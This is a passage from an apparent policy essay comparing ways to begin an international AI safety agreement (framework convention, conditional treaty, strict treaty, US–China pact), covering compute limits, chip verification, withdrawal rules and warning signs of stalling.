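If governments had fifteen years, a protocol at Kyoto's pace would be in force by January 2042, but its limits would not have started. One at the tobacco protocol's pace would still be four months from entering into force. Governments would at least have time to see a first attempt fail and try something else. They could also learn more about which AI systems are dangerous before restricting any. In this case, strict limits in 2027 would deprive people of years of benefits for protection they might not have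 needed yet.

### Three premises behind a framework convention

The argument for starting with a framework convention assumes that governments can agree only on vague terms now, that vague terms will lead to protocols, and that the protocols will arrive before serious harm.

The first premise is largely true of limits on what companies may build. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to stop the most advanced AI development, but even its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) accept in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that governments are not yet willing to do so. The premise is much weaker for reporting and testing. The EU's AI Act already has special rules for models whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that computers perform. Governments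 that can write such a threshold into their own law could probably agree to tell one another when a developer passes it.

The record supports the second premise mainly where compliance was affordable and states lost something by staying outside. Testing a model costs little compared with building it, so the premise might hold for rules on testing. A country that gave up a more capable model could lose a great deal, and it might fear that a rival would build the model instead. However, AI needs specialised chips from a small number of suppliers, so states could lose by staying outside an AI agreement in a way they never did with climate change.

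The third premise is false if change takes two years, and if change takes five, the premise holds only at the fastest pace on record. The case for a convention with only principles and procedures depends on all three premises, so it is weak. A convention could still be worth having for its research and reporting duties, as long as governments don't postpone stronger measures because of it.

### What to put in the first text

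Putting specific duties in the convention itself avoids the wait for a protocol. Good candidates include reporting serious incidents, declaring large training runs, protecting models against theft and allowing outside tests. But AI definitions could go out of date within a year or two, much faster than the tobacco convention's did. A sensible treaty would state the duties in its main text and put the definitions in an annex that is easy to change.

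Naming the protocols and setting dates for them would help only a little if governments could miss a deadline and set another, as they did with the Pandemic Agreement's annex. The deadline would be more effective if a default rule took effect when governments missed it. For example, the convention could require outside approval for AI training runs above a certain size from January 2029 unless a protocol had replaced that rule. States that disliked the default would have a reason to finish the protocol, but also a reason to refuse the convention, so the default would have to be mild enough for them to sign.

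Governments could instead negotiate the first protocols alongside the convention, as they did for conventional weapons in 1980 and plan to do for tax. This could save the 2.5 to 9.5 years that passed between the conventions and the adoption of their first major protocols. But it would require many more experts at once, and a dispute over one text could delay the others. To limit delays, governments could open the convention for ratification as soon as it was ready, even if a protocol was late.

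### Changing the rules after adoption

The power to adjust limits by vote is more valuable for AI than it was for ozone. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed to train a model of a given ability by about two-thirds each year. If so, a computing limit that governments wrote in January 2027 and brought into force in October 2030 would by then allow models as capable as those that needed about 60 times the limit when it was written. Even in the nine months that the first Montreal adjustments took, the required computing would fall by more than half. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review proposals to revise such limits at least once a year, or as often as every couple of months.

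The United States and China are unlikely to let other countries outvote them on a technology they consider vital to their security. The Montreal Protocol requires a majority within each of two groups of countries, and an AI treaty could similarly require both powers to vote in favour, giving only them a veto. The treaty could also restrict votes to changes within a range that every party had accepted in advance, such as lowering a computing limit to no less than a tenth of its original level.

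Provisional application lets states carry out a treaty before it is in force. Governments applied the GATT trade agreement this way from 1948 until 1995. States could have started carrying out the Kyoto Protocol more than seven years earlier by the same method, and the tobacco protocol nearly six years earlier. But a government can usually end provisional application by giving notice, and legislatures may resent duties they have not approved. Provisional application suits information exchange better than inspections of private companies, which often require new domestic laws.

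A duty can also begin when AI reaches a measured capability instead of on a fixed date. Governments might agree now that once AI can do most AI research without people, developers must stop larger training runs until they pass an audit. Governments that expect slow progress give up little by accepting this, and those that expect fast progress get a rule in time. This is the only option that suits the two-, five- and fifteen-year cases equally well.

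Its weakness is that AI's effect on the speed of research is hard to measure. Suppose the duty began when AI had made research at a leading company 1.5 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's findings that AI has already made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast, so the duty would apply. Tadepalli calculates a speedup of only about 1.1 times from the answers to OpenAI's survey, although he expects the true figure to be somewhat higher. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the relevant capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

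Companies may also disagree with evaluators about whether a model has passed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Tests of dangerous abilities have similar problems. Scholefield and colleagues explain that rewording a prompt can significantly change the result, and that nobody can anticipate every ability that might cause harm. A model probably can't help someone make a biological weapon if it can't answer questions about biology, but being able to answer them doesn't necessarily make it dangerous.

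A treaty could put the burden of proof on developers, so the duty applies unless they show a model is below the threshold. This would prevent a company from delaying the rules by withholding evidence, but it would sometimes stop harmless work. Narayanan suggests regulating fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. Inspectors might find it easier to check whether people still approve the main steps than to estimate how much AI has sped up the work.

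### Checks, access and exit

Verification from the first day would help governments that don't trust one another. Scher and colleagues argue that voluntary declarations wouldn't be enough, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. Their draft agreement would require owners to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

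Running at half their top speed, 16 chips would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the largest training run the draft agreement allows. If training methods kept improving at the recent rate, three years later the same chips could train an equally capable model in about eight weeks. Inspectors would then have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually ordinary computers, so the draft also bans research that would make training more efficient.

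Inspections could expose commercial and military secrets, and a new agency would need time to hire and train staff. A register of newly made chips would be an easier first step, because few companies make them. It would miss the chips people already own, so it would provide only partial assurance. Delaying the register would widen that gap, because more chips go into use every month.

Access to chips is also the most promising incentive for joining. Under the MIRI draft, only parties could operate large groups of AI chips or the factories that make them, and they would restrict exports to everyone else. But China has its own chip industry and has reason to see export controls as an attempt to hold it back. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, argues that such controls have failed to stop AI from spreading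 and make countries less willing to cooperate. Restrictions would probably attract more members if China helped write them and any state that accepted the rules could regain access.

Governments may refuse to sign an agreement they can't leave, but they get little security from one that others can leave overnight. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends limiting AI for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. A party could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a major AI data centre took about that long, so parties could respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up.

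The same figure also shows that short notice is dangerous, because a party that started building on the day it gave notice could be ready to train a large model when its duties ended. A longer notice period would give the others more warning but might lead a worried government to break the treaty instead of leaving it. Continued inspections during the notice period would help in either case. Finke acknowledges that companies could spend the fixed period preparing to expand as soon as it ended.

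### Three rivals to a framework convention

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty. Developers could train models above a computing threshold only under strict oversight, including audits of the models and of the developers' security and management. A network of government AI safety institutes could order a pause if it found the risks unacceptable. Much of this could start soon because several countries already have such institutes. The treaty could adopt better tests as researchers develop them.

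One objection is that the treaty would depend on tests that can't yet support such decisions. Scholefield and colleagues themselves cite a statement by Britain's institute that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The institutes would also need the power to stop companies, and no government has yet given an international body that power. Proposed thresholds also range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference.

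Scher and colleagues drafted a single strict treaty that would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for runs above 10²². They argue that nobody can predict when a model will become dangerous, and that governments have to stop development before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards they would have to control its use as well. The United States and China would form an executive council, which could later add members. Any amendment the two countries agreed on would take effect for every party, which would be much faster than ratification.

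Under the draft, other states would accept rules on which they have no vote. Any party could also, as a last resort, attack another country's AI facilities on credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI capable of destroying humanity. A mistaken intelligence report could therefore start a war. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan gives up useful AI, ends the American lead and could expose secrets, but they consider a race more dangerous. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* describes the text as meant for a world whose leaders already recognise the danger. For now, Scher and colleagues suggest a staged approach, starting with transparency and confidence-building. This would begin much as a framework convention does, but with the final limits already written down.

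An agreement that began with only the United States and China would involve the fewest negotiators and still cover most of the leading developers. Each government could make its restraint depend on the other's. A few powers can reach an agreement quickly once their leaders want one. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union settled a partial ban on nuclear tests in less than two weeks of final talks, and it was in force by October. But those talks followed years of failed attempts, and Scher and colleagues note that the later START treaty on nuclear weapons took nine years of intermittent negotiation.

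A pact between two countries would leave all others free to continue developing AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, a developer in another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The pact would have to attract or restrain other countries before then. Many governments would also resent a deal they did not help write, and the World Internet Conference wants a system centred on the United Nations.

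| First step | If major change takes two years | Five years | Fifteen years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework convention | Contacts and shared data at most | A protocol only at Montreal's pace | Probably a protocol, though perhaps not on the main risk |
| Conditional treaty | Some audits, if states apply it provisionally | Possible if the institutes get real powers early | Time to improve the tests |
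| Single strict treaty | Unlikely without a severe shock | Possible if leaders' views change | Hard to maintain as methods improve |
| US–China agreement | The best chance of any joint limit | Needs other countries to join | Too narrow on its own |

Governments can combine these first steps. The United States and China could begin with incident reports, a chip register and duties that take effect when AI systems reach agreed capabilities, and let other states join on the same terms. Meanwhile, a wider convention could cover research, national reports and the sharing of benefits. Governments might use each forum as an excuse for delay in the other, as happened with the climate talks and controls on HFCs. But this combination seems less likely to fail completely than any of the four first steps alone, because it doesn't depend on one forecast being right.

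### Early signs that a convention is stalling

One of these signs alone might mean little, but several within the first three years would be a good reason to move the main work to a smaller group or another forum.

- The first COP ends without a voting rule, as the climate convention's did.
- The parties have no mandate for a first protocol within two years of the convention's entry into force. The climate parties agreed on theirs after about one year and the tobacco parties after a little over two.
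- Most ratifications come from countries that have no leading AI developers or chip makers.
- A fifth or more of the national reports are missing, or companies keep the most important test results out of them.
- A computing limit stays the same for a year while developers reach the same abilities with much less computing.
- Evaluators think a model may have passed an agreed threshold, but the parties respond only by commissioning another study.
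- The parties postpone a review, or hold it but refuse to connect its findings to anyone's duties.
- A deadline for a protocol passes and the only consequence is a new deadline.
- Inspectors have a mandate but no budget, or no access to the largest data centres.
- Governments cite the convention as a reason not to act at home or negotiate elsewhere.
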